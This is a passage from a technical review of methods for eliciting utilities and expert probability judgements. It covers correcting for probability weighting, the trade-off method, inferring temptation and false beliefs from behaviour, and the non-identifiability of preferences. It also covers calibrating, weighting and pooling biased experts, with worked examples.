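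The right values also differ greatly from person to person. Suppose γ is 0.45 for one respondent and 0.77 for another, a gap about as wide as the average interquartile range among the students. If both state a probability of 0.7, correcting for probability weighting gives utilities of 0.38 and 0.63. An analyst who used γ = 0.61 for both would get a utility of 0.53, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

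Some researchers doubt the theory itself. Andreoni and Sprenger strongly reject its account of probability weighting. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, the vast majority of participants seemed to subtract losses from the money they had been given and consider what remained. If so, loss aversion would have had little effect on their choices. People may not treat years of life the way these participants treated money. Still, the correction is easier to defend for a group average than for a single patient.

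With a Gaussian process, the analyst can put the correction in the response model instead of applying it to each answer first. If weighting is the only bias, a stated probability y for outcome x becomes

$$y=w^{-1}\{u(x)\}+\varepsilon,$$

where w⁻¹ is the inverse of the weighting function. The order matters because the correction changes the size of the errors. Around a stated probability of 0.5, a slip of 0.05 moves the corrected utility by about 0.03. A respondent who says 1 instead of 0.95 moves it from 0.79 to 1. An analyst who corrected the answers first, and then assumed equal noise in all of them, would trust the extreme answers far too much. The price is that the posterior is no longer normal, as with choices between two options.

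### The trade-off method

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) instead looked for questions in which the probability weight cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know it.

In their main experiment, respondents imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before anyone could tell which disease it was. The common operation would give them 5 more years of life under disease 1 and 6 under disease 2. The new operation would give only 2 years under disease 1. The respondents stated how many years, x₁, it would have to give under disease 2 to be as good as the common operation. The next question put x₁ in place of the 6 years and asked for x₂, and so on up to x₄.

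Let s be the weight that a respondent gives to disease 2. The first answer means that

$$s\,u(x_1)+(1-s)\,u(2)=s\,u(6)+(1-s)\,u(5),$$

which rearranges to

$$u(x_1)-u(6)=\frac{1-s}{s}\,\{u(5)-u(2)\}.$$

The second answer gives the same right-hand side for u(x₂) − u(x₁), and the later answers give it for the later differences. Each step therefore adds the same amount of utility, whatever s is. If 6 years has utility 0 and x₄ has utility 1, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ have utilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

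For example, a respondent who values every year equally answers 9, 12, 15 and 18 years if s = 0.5, and about 11.3, 16.7, 22 and 27.3 years if s = 0.36. The steps are longer in the second case but equal within each, so the analyst correctly finds a straight line both times. Wakker and Deneffe didn't even tell their respondents the exact probabilities of the diseases.

The average answers of the 41 people in the analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grow from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so later years add less utility than earlier ones. Twenty of them also answered probability-equivalent questions about their own x₁, x₂ and x₃. Expected utility predicts answers of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but the averages were 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. In a second experiment, about investments, the averages were 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79. Answers to certainty-equivalent questions were closer to the trade-off results,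 and for money the difference was not significant.

Probability weighting alone cannot explain the answers about life. With γ = 0.61, a person whose utility for x₁ is 0.25 would state a probability of 0.18, well below 0.25. Adding loss aversion with λ = 2.25 gives predictions of 0.42, 0.79 and 0.95 for the three questions. All three differ from the expected-utility values in the right direction, but the first is too low and the other two are too high.

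The method works only if the weight s stays the same throughout, the two fixed outcomes (here 2 and 5 years) lie outside the range the analyst is measuring, and the outcomes are all gains or all losses. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, point out that because of the last condition, the method can measure utility for gains and for losses only separately. Later, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, extended it to measure loss aversion too, without assuming a particular curve for utility.

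Another practical weakness is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the typical error in the ninth value is three times that in the first. The questions are also harder than standard gambles. Wakker and Deneffe dropped 13 of the 54 people in the experiment about life, four of them because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Across both experiments, 16 of 81 people added the same number each time. Their answers are consistent and imply that their utility function is a straight line, but may reflect only a wish to finish quickly.

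The comparison with other methods is also limited because the trade-off questions always came first and supplied the outcomes for the rest. A mistake in someone's x₄ would affect their later answers too. The methods gave different results, but the case for trusting the trade-off method over the others is mainly algebraic.

Trade-off answers suit a Gaussian process because the equation u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6) is linear in u, just as areas under an expert's density are linear in the density. If the errors in these differences are normal and the analyst has fixed the scale of u, the posterior is also normal. The response model also needs no weighting function.

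### Inferring temptation and false beliefs

Distorted probabilities are only one source of bias. People also give in to temptation and act on false beliefs, so what they choose most often may not be what they value most. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer these biases together with preferences from a person's actions.

They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the 30th day, the preference reverses. A naive person doesn't foresee this, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

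Evans and colleagues use a small map with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in there instead. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her and the cafe 20, with k = 1 per step. At the start, the donut shop is five steps away and the cafe seven, so their discounted values are 1.67 and 2.5, and she sets out for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 10 and the cafe, now two steps away, only 6.7. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She takes a nine-step route that avoids the shop, because even at that distance the cafe is worth 2.0 to her at the start, more than the donut's 1.67.

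If the analyst knows that Alice is naive and that k = 1, he can infer limits on her preferences from her route. The cafe must be worth more than 13.3, or she would have gone straight for a donut, and less than 30, or she would have walked past the shop. An analyst using a model without temptation would conclude from the same walk that she prefers donuts, and would have to treat her route as a random error.

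In practice, the analyst doesn't know k or Alice's type. The method puts a prior on the utilities, the beliefs, k, the amount of random error, and whether the person discounts, and then computes a joint posterior. In one example, a person chose the donut shop on two trips and the cafe on one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe.

To test the method, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same behaviour:

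- One group of 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the cafe on two earlier trips. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.
- Other participants saw a single trip and had no such background. They wrote their own explanations, 31 people for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also rated these explanations higher.
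- A third group of 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent of them thought the person preferred the cafe.

The last result is a split of about 27 to 23, too close to distinguish from an even one, but it does show that many people don't simply count choices. The walkers were imaginary and had no true preferences, so the experiments tested whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether they are correct.

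### Many combinations of bias and utility fit the same answers

Every method so far assumes something about the form of the bias. To see why, suppose the patient's answer about outcome x is h(u(x)), where u is the utility and h is an increasing function that describes the bias. If the analyst knows neither function, a stated probability of 0.65 could mean a utility of 0.5 distorted as prospect theory describes, or a utility of 0.65 with no distortion. More generally, for any increasing function g, replacing u with g(u) and h with a function that first undoes g and then applies h leaves every answer unchanged. Gaussian process priors on both functions will produce a posterior, but the priors determine how it divides the answers between bias and utility.

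Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. The observer tries to explain the behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which can be any rule for turning wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function can fit the behaviour, because some planner turns it into exactly those actions.

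The usual solution to such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In the second, the person wants to do what they do, and does it perfectly. In the third, the person wants the opposite and fails every time.

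A program can reproduce the behaviour from any explanation that fits by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

Even for a sensible explanation, it takes only a few lines of code to reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner reverse it back. The explanation that a patient wants less pain and chooses fairly well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the patient wants more pain and chooses badly in a way that produces the same choices.

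Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture, and their whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. But the reversed explanation is enough to show that the observer cannot identify the right explanation by simplicity alone. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational.

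Elicitation already makes one such assumption, that the respondent understands the question and tries to answer it truthfully. This excludes the patient who secretly wants more pain, but it does not determine the shape of h. Analysts have therefore tried several kinds of further assumptions.

One approach is to vary the format of the questions, which helps only if at least one format has a known or restricted distortion. If two formats have different unknown distortions, the analyst can replace u with g(u) and adjust both distortions to fit the same answers. The trade-off method can be that format, because the probability weighting cancels. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiment, the average stated probabilities were 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88 for utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which gives three points on the curve h for probability-equivalent questions.

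Without such a fixed point, making the methods agree can even be harmful. When Bleichrodt and colleagues searched a wider range of parameters for the closest agreement, the search sometimes produced extreme values that made every utility almost zero, so the five methods agreed but the utilities were useless.

Another possible assumption is that everyone has the same bias h. This helps if the analyst also knows how utilities are distributed in the population. For example, if half of all people have a utility above 0.5 for some outcome, and half of all stated probabilities are above 0.65, then h(0.5) = 0.65. Without the distribution, the same g can still transform everyone's utilities at once. The large differences in γ among the students also make a common h doubtful.

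The analyst can also decide which answers or actions to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising early attempt to learn the planner, the process that turns a person's preferences into actions. It starts by assuming that the person is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts the planner to fit systematic mistakes. Wakker and Deneffe would show respondents their inconsistencies and let them decide which answers to change. But people's judgements of their own rationality can also change. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on a puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument for the other side.

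Agreement between measures with different sources of bias is more persuasive. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2006) measured the utility of money from choices between gambles and from direct judgements of how strongly people preferred one amount to another, which involve no probabilities. Under prospect theory, the choices gave one consistent utility function, and it agreed well with the direct judgements. The two did not have to agree, because direct judgements could be any increasing transformation of the utilities that govern choices between gambles. The comparison could still have missed a distortion common to both measures, and no later event reveals a person's true utility in the way that a bearing's failure tests an engineer's forecast.

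## Correcting biased experts with questions whose answers are known

Once a bearing has failed, the analyst can compare its lifetime with the engineer's forecast. Calibration data consist of many such pairs of an expert's past answer and the true answer. They can reveal a bias even when the expert's answers are consistent with each other.

Questions with known answers most often reveal overconfidence. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) reports that many people's 90 per cent intervals contain the truth only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (Hartley and French, 2020) examines two studies of real experts. In one, four experts on child health insurance in Arkansas each answered ten questions with known answers, and 58 per cent of the true values lay outside their 90 per cent intervals. The figure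 was 30 per cent for the best expert and 80 per cent for the worst. In the other, which involved fourteen experts on a wasting disease of deer, just over half of the true values lay outside. Hartley and French have yet to see a real study in which experts were consistently underconfident.

Clemen and Lichtendahl cite five studies in which training improved people's intervals, but none in which it removed the bias. They therefore correct the answers afterwards. As in the external approach of Lindley and colleagues, they aim to estimate the true value rather than report what the expert believes.

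### Stretching an expert's intervals

Clemen and Lichtendahl start from an expert's 5th percentile L, median M and 95th percentile U, and replace them with

$$M^*=\kappa M,\qquad L^*=M^*-\alpha_L(M-L),\qquad U^*=M^*+\alpha_U(U-M).$$

The multiplier κ corrects a tendency to guess too high or too low. The factors α_L and α_U stretch the lower and upper parts of the interval, so values above 1 indicate overconfidence. The model assumes that an expert's κ, α_L and α_U stay the same across questions.

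To estimate κ, α_L and α_U, the analyst turns the corrected percentiles into a density that is constant between L* and M* and between M* and U*, with exponential tails on either side. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the product of the densities they give to the true values in the calibration data. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior for all three parameters.

In their example, seven experts had estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. For Expert 3, 18 of the true values fell outside the 90 per cent intervals, whereas a calibrated expert would have expected two or three. The posterior medians were κ = 0.41, α_L = 2.07 and α_U = 7.73. For the next year, Expert 3 gave a median of 712, with limits of 572 and 865. Using the posterior medians, the corrected median is 0.41 × 712 = 292, the lower limit is 292 − 2.07 × 140 = 2 and the upper limit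 is 292 + 7.73 × 153 = 1,475. Averaging over the whole posterior gives a median of 335, with limits of 2 and 1,490.

This interval is wider than the range of all 26 earlier counts, which ran from 12 to 823. An analyst who ignored Expert 3 and looked only at the past counts would have given a narrower one. The interval is so wide partly because a single multiplier cannot correct forecasts that are roughly right at first and much too high later. In the first 13 years, Expert 3's medians averaged 297 and the true counts averaged 272. In the last 13, the medians averaged 540 and the true counts averaged 319.

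Hartley and French simplify the correction further by fixing κ at 1. They argue that three percentiles per question cannot support three separate corrections, so the priors would largely determine the result. But the likelihood uses all the true values, which carry information about κ, and Expert 3's medians clearly needed correcting. Fixing κ made only a modest difference in the Arkansas study. When they used five percentiles per question and let κ vary, no cumulative probability in the final distributions changed by more than 0.12.

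When each expert has answered only a few calibration questions, the analyst can also learn from the other experts. Clemen and Lichtendahl do this by treating each expert's κ, α_L and α_U as draws from distributions common to all seven experts. This also gives a correction for a new expert who has answered no calibration questions. If the new expert gives percentiles of 400, 450 and 500, the corrected percentiles are 38, 417 and 1,202. This correction relies entirely on the assumption that the new expert resembles the other seven.

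### Recalibrating the probabilities of events

When the expert gives the probability of an event instead of an interval, the analyst can correct its log-odds with a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c}=\tau+\gamma\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where p is the stated probability and c the corrected one. A γ below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence. A negative τ lowers every probability, which corrects a tendency to expect too many events. The rain forecaster in the example from Lindley and colleagues, whose coherent 0.73 meant 0.88 to the analyst, had γ = 2 and τ = 0.

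Suppose events that the engineer gives a probability of 0.5 happen 40 per cent of the time, and events that she gives 0.9 happen 75 per cent of the time. On the log-odds scale, the line through these two points has intercept τ = −0.41 and slope γ = 0.68. The analyst then corrects her next 0.7 to 0.54 and her next 0.1 to 0.13. With a longer record, the analyst can estimate τ and γ by logistic regression of the outcomes on her stated log-odds.

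The record has to be fairly long. If the expert gives a probability of 0.8 to each of twenty events and fourteen of them happen, the observed frequency is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.10, so the analyst cannot tell whether 0.8 was too high.

Recalibration can also make coherent answers incoherent. If the engineer gives 0.7 to failure within ten years and 0.3 to survival beyond that, the line above turns them into 0.54 and 0.27, which sum to only 0.81. This happens because τ is not zero. With τ = 0, the recalibrated probabilities of an event and its opposite would still sum to 1. An analyst who needs τ must either settle whether to ask about each event or its opposite, or adjust the probabilities afterwards so that they sum to 1.

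*Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) applies a similar correction to groups of people. Its data contain forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 questions about international politics, and forecasters rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. The model assumes that forecasters at each level of expertise multiply the log-odds justified by the available information by a factor b specific to that level. A factor above 1 means overconfidence. Doubling every b and halving all the justified log-odds leaves the observed forecasts just as probable under the model, so the forecasts alone determine only the ratios between the factors. Satopää and colleagues therefore fix one factor at 1 and set the overall scale in a separate calibration step.

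Some researchers make an assumption about the bias instead of using known answers. Lee and Danileiko (2014), in *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates*, asked 145 people to estimate 40 percentages from general knowledge and another 145 to estimate 40 percentages and probabilities about football. Their model assumes that people shrink the true log-odds towards zero by different amounts and answer with different precision. In both experiments, its estimates were more accurate than the mean or median answer, without using any true answers. But how strongly people shrink log-odds on average cannot be determined from the answers, for the same reason as with Satopää's factors, so the prior has to supply it. If a group exaggerated instead, the assumption would move the estimates in the wrong direction.

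### A bias that depends on the true value

The corrections described so far use the same few numbers whatever the true value. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) lets the bias vary with the true value. The experts assess the status of a fish stock, which is the ratio of its present biomass to its biomass before fishing. This ratio lies between 0 and 1, and experts tend to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones.

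Let x be the true status. Expert j's estimate has mean

$$\mu_j(x)=x+\beta_j(x),$$

where β_j is the bias function, the expert's expected error at each true value. If an expert's estimates average 0.3 for stocks whose status is really 0.1, then β(0.1) = 0.2. The estimates scatter around μ_j(x) according to a beta distribution, with variance μ_j(x){1 − μ_j(x)}/(η + 1). A large η means that the expert makes nearly the same error every time. The analyst can correct for β but not for the scatter.

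A Gaussian process b_j(x) with mean zero and a squared exponential kernel supplies the shape of the bias. Because μ_j(x) must stay between 0 and 1, the analyst cannot simply add b_j(x) to x, and Perälä and colleagues compare three ways to connect them:

| Prior | Formula for μ(x) | Assumption before any calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x + b(x), kept between 0 and 1 | Near 0 and 1, the expert errs towards the middle |
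| Log-odds | Log-odds of μ(x) = log-odds of x + b(x) | Too high and too low are equally likely at every x |
| Uniform | Φ{b(x)/σ}, where σ is the standard deviation of b(x) | Every average answer is equally likely, whatever the truth |

At x = 0.1, for example, the additive prior allows an average answer of 0.4 but none below 0, so the expected bias is positive. The log-odds prior is more balanced. If b(0.1) is 1, the average answer is 0.23, and if it is −1, the average answer is 0.04. Both priors start from the assumption that the expert's answers rise with the truth, which the uniform prior drops. Since b(x)/σ is standard normal, Φ(b(x)/σ) is uniform at every x, so only the calibration data can show that the expert knows anything.

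In simulations with a single expert, the first two priors estimated the bias function best when there was no bias. The uniform prior's accuracy stayed about the same as the bias grew, and the log-odds prior did worst when the bias was largest. All three improved with more calibration questions and less scatter.

Each expert also states how sure they are by giving a beta distribution for the stock's status, with mean m and a number s that acts like a sample size, so a large s means a narrow distribution. Perälä and colleagues set η = ρs, where ρ is a reliability parameter that the model estimates for each expert. Suppose an expert gives a mean of 0.35 with s = 50, which implies a standard deviation of 0.067. If ρ = 0.3, then η = 15, and answers with a mean of 0.35 have a standard deviation of 0.12, so the expert is overconfident by nearly a factor of two. The prior for ρ has a mean of 1, with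 about 60 per cent of its probability between 0.5 and 2. An analyst who doesn't trust the experts' stated certainty at all can ignore s and estimate a single η for each expert.

Similar experts may have similar biases, so Perälä and colleagues give each group of experts its own Gaussian process and let each member's bias function vary around it. The estimate of an expert's bias then relies mostly on the expert's own answers where there are many, and more on the group's answers where there are few.

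### From a new answer back to the truth

The fitted model predicts an expert's answer from the truth, but for a new stock the analyst has the answer and wants the truth. Bayes' theorem reverses the direction. With one expert, whose new estimate is m, and calibration data C,

$$p(x\mid m,C)\propto p(x)\int p(m\mid \mu(x),\eta)\;p(\mu,\eta\mid C)\;d\mu\,d\eta.$$

The integral averages over the bias functions that are plausible given the calibration data. With several experts, the analyst multiplies their likelihoods before averaging. Perälä and colleagues use a uniform prior for x.

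Suppose the calibration data establish that an expert's mean answer is μ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, so that the expert says on average 0.2 for an exhausted stock (x = 0) and 0.8 for an untouched one (x = 1). An answer of 0.35 then corresponds to x = (0.35 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.25. With η = 24, the answer has a standard deviation of 0.095, or 0.095/0.6 = 0.16 on the scale of x. The correction removes the bias but magnifies the scatter, because the expert's answer moves by only 60 per cent as much as the stock. If the slope were 0.2, the standard deviation would be almost 0.5, and the answer would provide little information about x. If μ were flat, the answer would provide none, and the model would automatically give it no weight.

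If the curve rises, falls and rises again, several true values can fit the same answer. A single bad answer in the calibration data can give the curve this shape. In a simulated example by Perälä and colleagues, one very low answer for a stock with a status near 0.5 pulled the fitted curve down there. When the expert then gave 0.35 for a new stock, the posterior had two peaks, a higher one near the true status and a lower one far from it. The posterior mean could then lie between the peaks, where the status is unlikely to be.

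Perälä and colleagues handle this by adding a separate random error for every combination of expert and stock. The error term can absorb one strange answer without changing the curve, but it also widens the posteriors everywhere. None of their three priors requires μ(x) to rise with x. An analyst who is sure that it does could add that condition to exclude the bends, though a single bad answer could still flatten the curve.

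### Six experts and twenty fish stocks

Two inexperienced, two novice and two experienced assessors each judged 20 stocks. They saw the kind of information available for poorly studied fisheries, such as catch history and a few measurements of fish length. For 18 stocks, the "true" status was an estimate from a full assessment with much more data. The other two stocks were simulated, so their status was known exactly.

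Perälä and colleagues left out one stock at a time, fitted the model to the other 19 and predicted the missing one. They scored each prediction by the logarithm of the posterior density at the true status and averaged the scores. A uniform guess has density 1 everywhere and so scores 0. The table gives the average scores for the twelve versions of the model:

| Version | Additive prior | Log-odds prior | Uniform prior |
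|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only, separate experts | 0.030 | −0.033 | 0.059 |
| Estimates and stated confidence, separate experts | −1.361 | 0.104 | 0.138 |
| Estimates only, grouped experts | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.168 |
| Estimates and stated confidence, grouped experts | 0.048 | 0.071 | 0.095 |

The six experts' own distributions scored between −0.007 and −6.806, so all of them did worse than a uniform guess. Linear pooling, which averages the six densities with equal weights, scored 0.035. Logarithmic pooling, which in effect multiplies the densities, scored −1.327. If one expert rules out the true status, logarithmic pooling gives it almost no probability. The 90 per cent intervals from logarithmic pooling contained the true status for only 8 of the 20 stocks, compared with 19 for linear pooling.

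Perälä and colleagues conclude that every version of their model improved on the uncalibrated experts, which is true of the average expert, who scored −2.60, but not of the best, who scored −0.007. The versions that scored −0.033 and −1.361 both did worse than the best expert, and two other uncalibrated experts also beat the version that scored −1.361. Perälä and colleagues attribute both results to one stock, for which one expert gave a very bad answer. If the version that scored −1.361 averaged 0.1 on the other 19 stocks, it must have scored about −29 on that one, which means it gave the true status a density of practically zero. Grouping the experts reduced the influence of that expert's answer.

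The gain from the best version is also small. A score of 0.168 means that the density at the true status was on average 1.18 times that of a uniform guess (geometric mean). For most stocks the posterior was much more informative, but one or two complete failures lowered the average. The best version's total lead over linear pooling across the 20 stocks is 2.7, which a single failure could erase. Its score is also the best of twelve on the same 20 stocks, so an analyst who chose one version in advance should expect a lower score. The evidence for the uniform prior is firmer, because all four versions that used it beat linear pooling.

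Using the experts' stated confidence helped less consistently. With the uniform prior, it raised the score from 0.059 to 0.138 when the model treated the experts separately, but lowered it from 0.168 to 0.095 when the model grouped them. The best version ignored stated confidence. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the truth for 16 of the 20 stocks, so they may still have been somewhat too narrow.

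Most of the useful information came from four experts, whose fitted curves show mean answers that rose steadily with the true status. The curves for the other two were so uncertain that their answers were of little use, and the model gave those answers less weight without excluding them.

### Whether the bias carries over

All these corrections assume that an expert has the same bias on the calibration questions as on the questions that matter. Suppose the analyst has learned the curve μ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, but the expert is unbiased for a new kind of stock. The expert correctly says 0.35, and the analyst changes it to 0.25. Collecting more calibration data on the old kinds of stock would only make the analyst more certain of 0.25.

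The fisheries study tests only the weakest form of this assumption. When one stock is left out, biases on the other 19 help predict answers about it, but the same experts judged all 20 stocks in one study with the same kind of information. The study doesn't show whether the biases would persist a year later or in another fishery.

In the Arkansas study, the gap between the calibration questions and the questions of interest was wider. One calibration question asked for the ratio of uninsured children in Arkansas to those in Louisiana, which somebody could look up. One question of interest asked what proportion of adolescents would have a routine check-up in 2020 if a federal insurance programme were not renewed in 2013. An expert might be too sure about existing statistics and suitably cautious about hypothetical futures, or the reverse. If the programme is renewed, nobody will observe the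 true answer to the second question, so nobody can check whether the correction helped.

The analyst can allow for a change in bias by adding an error term for new questions. If the shift in bias has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the expert with slope 0.6, it adds an error with standard deviation 0.05/0.6 = 0.083 to the estimate of x, and the total standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 0.18. The analyst has to judge the size of the shift unless calibration data from several settings are available.

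Another option is to model what the bias depends on. Perälä and colleagues suggest including the expert's years of experience or the amount of data available for each stock. *Modeling local predictive ability with power-transformed Gaussian process regression* (Oelrich and Villani, 2024) uses a Gaussian process to describe how a forecaster's accuracy varies with circumstances, such as the stage of the business cycle. The estimate of accuracy becomes more uncertain where the forecaster has no record in similar circumstances. The paper's application combines statistical models that predict bicycle rentals in Washington, so it doesn't show how well the method works for people, who usually have far fewer past forecasts.

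Calibration itself can also change the experts. Hartley and French assume a constant bias partly because experts usually answer all the questions in one exercise. If the analyst gathered calibration data over several years, the experts could learn from their mistakes, and the old correction would be too strong. Perälä and colleagues add that experts may already know some of the calibration answers, which would make them look better than they are.

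An expert who expects a correction may also try to cancel it. If the engineer knows that the analyst will double the width of her intervals, she could halve them first. Savage warned in 1971 that an analyst and an expert who adjust to each other in this way may be "on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong reply, but believe that most experts would prefer to be calibrated.

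The assumption is safest when the calibration questions are a sample of the real ones. Perälä and colleagues give the example of botanists who estimate by eye how much of a plot a plant covers. A researcher can accurately measure a few randomly chosen plots and use them to correct the estimates for the rest. With machine components, the analyst can collect forecasts first and update the correction as each component fails, but neither method is possible for a disaster that has never happened.

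### Weighting experts instead of correcting them

The most widely used alternative is Roger Cooke's classical model, which leaves each expert's distribution unchanged and uses the calibration questions to set weights for a linear pool. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of two scores. The first is the p-value of a test of whether the true values fall between the expert's percentiles as often as they should. The second rewards narrow distributions.

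Expert 3 in the space-debris study shows how weighting differs from correction. Of the 26 true values, 12 fell below the expert's 5th percentile and 6 above the 95th, while a calibrated expert would average 1.3 in each. The p-value is less than one in a billion, so weighting would give Expert 3 practically no influence. Clemen and Lichtendahl instead keep Expert 3 and widen the intervals. Correction makes better use of an expert who is always wrong in the same way, but weighting is safer if the bias is likely to change, because it never moves an expert's answer in the wrong direction.

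According to Hartley and French, the classical model often gives most experts a weight of zero and sometimes gives all the weight to one person. In the Arkansas study, it gave two of the four experts weights of 23 and 77 per cent and the other two zero. For the question about adolescents' check-ups, the classical model gave a 90 per cent interval from 10 to 26 per cent. Hartley and French's method, which corrects all four experts and then combines them, gave 8 to 42 per cent. They compared the two methods' distributions but not their accuracy, so the wider interval may be better calibrated or just less informative.

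Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, avoid calibration questions, which take experts' time and are hard to choose well. They designed their method for Delphi studies, in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Such studies usually end with an equally weighted average, but Wilson and colleagues treat the final answers as data. In their model, each expert's median varies around a group average, and the group averages vary around an overall average. The logarithms of the distances from the medians to the outer percentiles vary in the same way. The posterior for the overall averages gives the combined distribution.

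Grouping the experts keeps a large faction from dominating the result. In an invented example based on a real study of flooding, eight experts give probabilities from 0.33 to 0.49 that a pump will fail, and two with a different line of reasoning give 0.09 and 0.11. The plain average is 0.35, but the model gives 0.30 because it treats the eight similar answers as partly repeating one another.

Wilson and colleagues tested the method for quantities on 45 studies from a database at Delft University of Technology, using the calibration questions only to score the results. They calculated a probability of 0.999 that their method has a higher mean log score than equal weights, but only 0.66 that it beats the classical model. This is weak support for their claim that the method outperforms the classical model, but it suggests that an analyst can do about as well without calibration questions. None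 of the data came from the kind of Delphi study for which they designed the method.

A method can compensate for experts' overconfidence without using questions whose answers are known. In one of the 45 studies, on erosion in dams, eleven experts gave intervals that were mostly too narrow, but the combined intervals were much wider and contained all eleven true values. The experts' disagreement made the model's estimate of the overall median uncertain, which widened the combined intervals. This widening would shrink with a larger panel. With an unlimited number of experts and groups, the model's estimate of the overall median would be exact, and the combined interval would be about as narrow as a typical expert's. The method also cannot correct a bias that all the experts share.

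A method like that of Perälä and colleagues could use calibration questions to correct that shared bias. But they compared their model only with equally weighted pools, and left out Cooke's weights because these would have required many further choices. The fisheries results therefore don't show whether an analyst with calibration data should use it to correct the experts' answers or to weight the experts.

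## Choosing questions that expose inconsistency and limit bias

Correction and weighting use answers an expert has already given. An analyst still planning the interview can choose questions whose answers will also provide information about the expert's errors.

### Repeated questions and second routes

Suppose the engineer states a probability of p + b + b₁ + ε₁ for an early bearing failure, where p is the probability the analyst wants, b is a bias that affects her answers in every format, b₁ is a bias specific to this format, and ε₁ is random error. If the analyst repeats the question an hour later, only the random error changes, to ε₂, and the two answers differ by ε₁ − ε₂. Both biases cancel, so repetition cannot reveal either one. With ten repeated questions, the analyst can estimate the standard deviation of the random error to within about 22 per cent, as long as the engineer doesn't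 remember her earlier answers.

A question in another format has its own bias, b₂, and the difference becomes

$$(b_1-b_2)+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2).$$

Falconer and colleagues describe bets that can serve as this second route. The analyst offers the engineer a choice between two bets. In the first, she wins £60 if the bearing fails within six years and loses £40 if it does not. In the second, she loses £60 if it fails in that time and wins £40 if it does not. If p is her probability of failure within six years, the first bet has an expected value of 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40 pounds and the second has the opposite value, so she should choose the first only if p is at least 0.4. If she chooses it after stating a probability of 0.3, her answers are inconsistent. Building a whole distribution this way would take so many bets that the expert would tire, but a few can check probabilities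 she has already stated.

One such check is rarely conclusive. If the random error in each numerical answer has a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two formats has a standard deviation of 0.07, so one check could easily miss a format bias of 0.1. Averaging the difference over ten quantities reduces its standard deviation to 0.022, which makes a bias of 0.1 easy to detect. But the shared bias b cancels from this difference too. If a recent failure makes the engineer too pessimistic about bearings, she will overstate the probability and also choose the wrong bet.

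### Showing the expert the fitted curve

After fitting a curve, the analyst can show the expert what it implies and ask whether she agrees. In the gasket example, a log-normal and a log-logistic distribution both fitted the engineer's quartiles, but the 99th percentile is 87 years under the log-normal and 145 years under the log-logistic. If the engineer would accept whichever figure she was shown, her agreement is almost no evidence about the tail.

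If several experts gave similar quartiles, an analyst could measure this effect by showing 87 years to a random half of them and 145 years to the rest. If the experts shown the higher figure then settled on values averaging 29 years more, the difference in displayed figures would have shifted the answers by half of the 58-year gap. With a single expert, the analyst can ask for the 99th percentile before showing any curve and compare the answer with what each distribution implies.

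Bojke and colleagues (2021) asked 72 students at the University of York for a probability distribution, then showed each student a summary of the views of a group that the researchers had invented. Thirty-two students revised their distributions. They were more likely to do so when the summary disagreed with them, especially if it was also more certain than they were. Among students who had answered by placing chips in bins, 57 per cent revised, compared with 32 per cent of those who had stated quartiles. The influence of the group's apparent certainty suggests that many students were changing their opinion, not just bringing their answers closer to a settled belief. The difference between formats doesn't show this by itself, because one format might cause more mistakes that students then correct.

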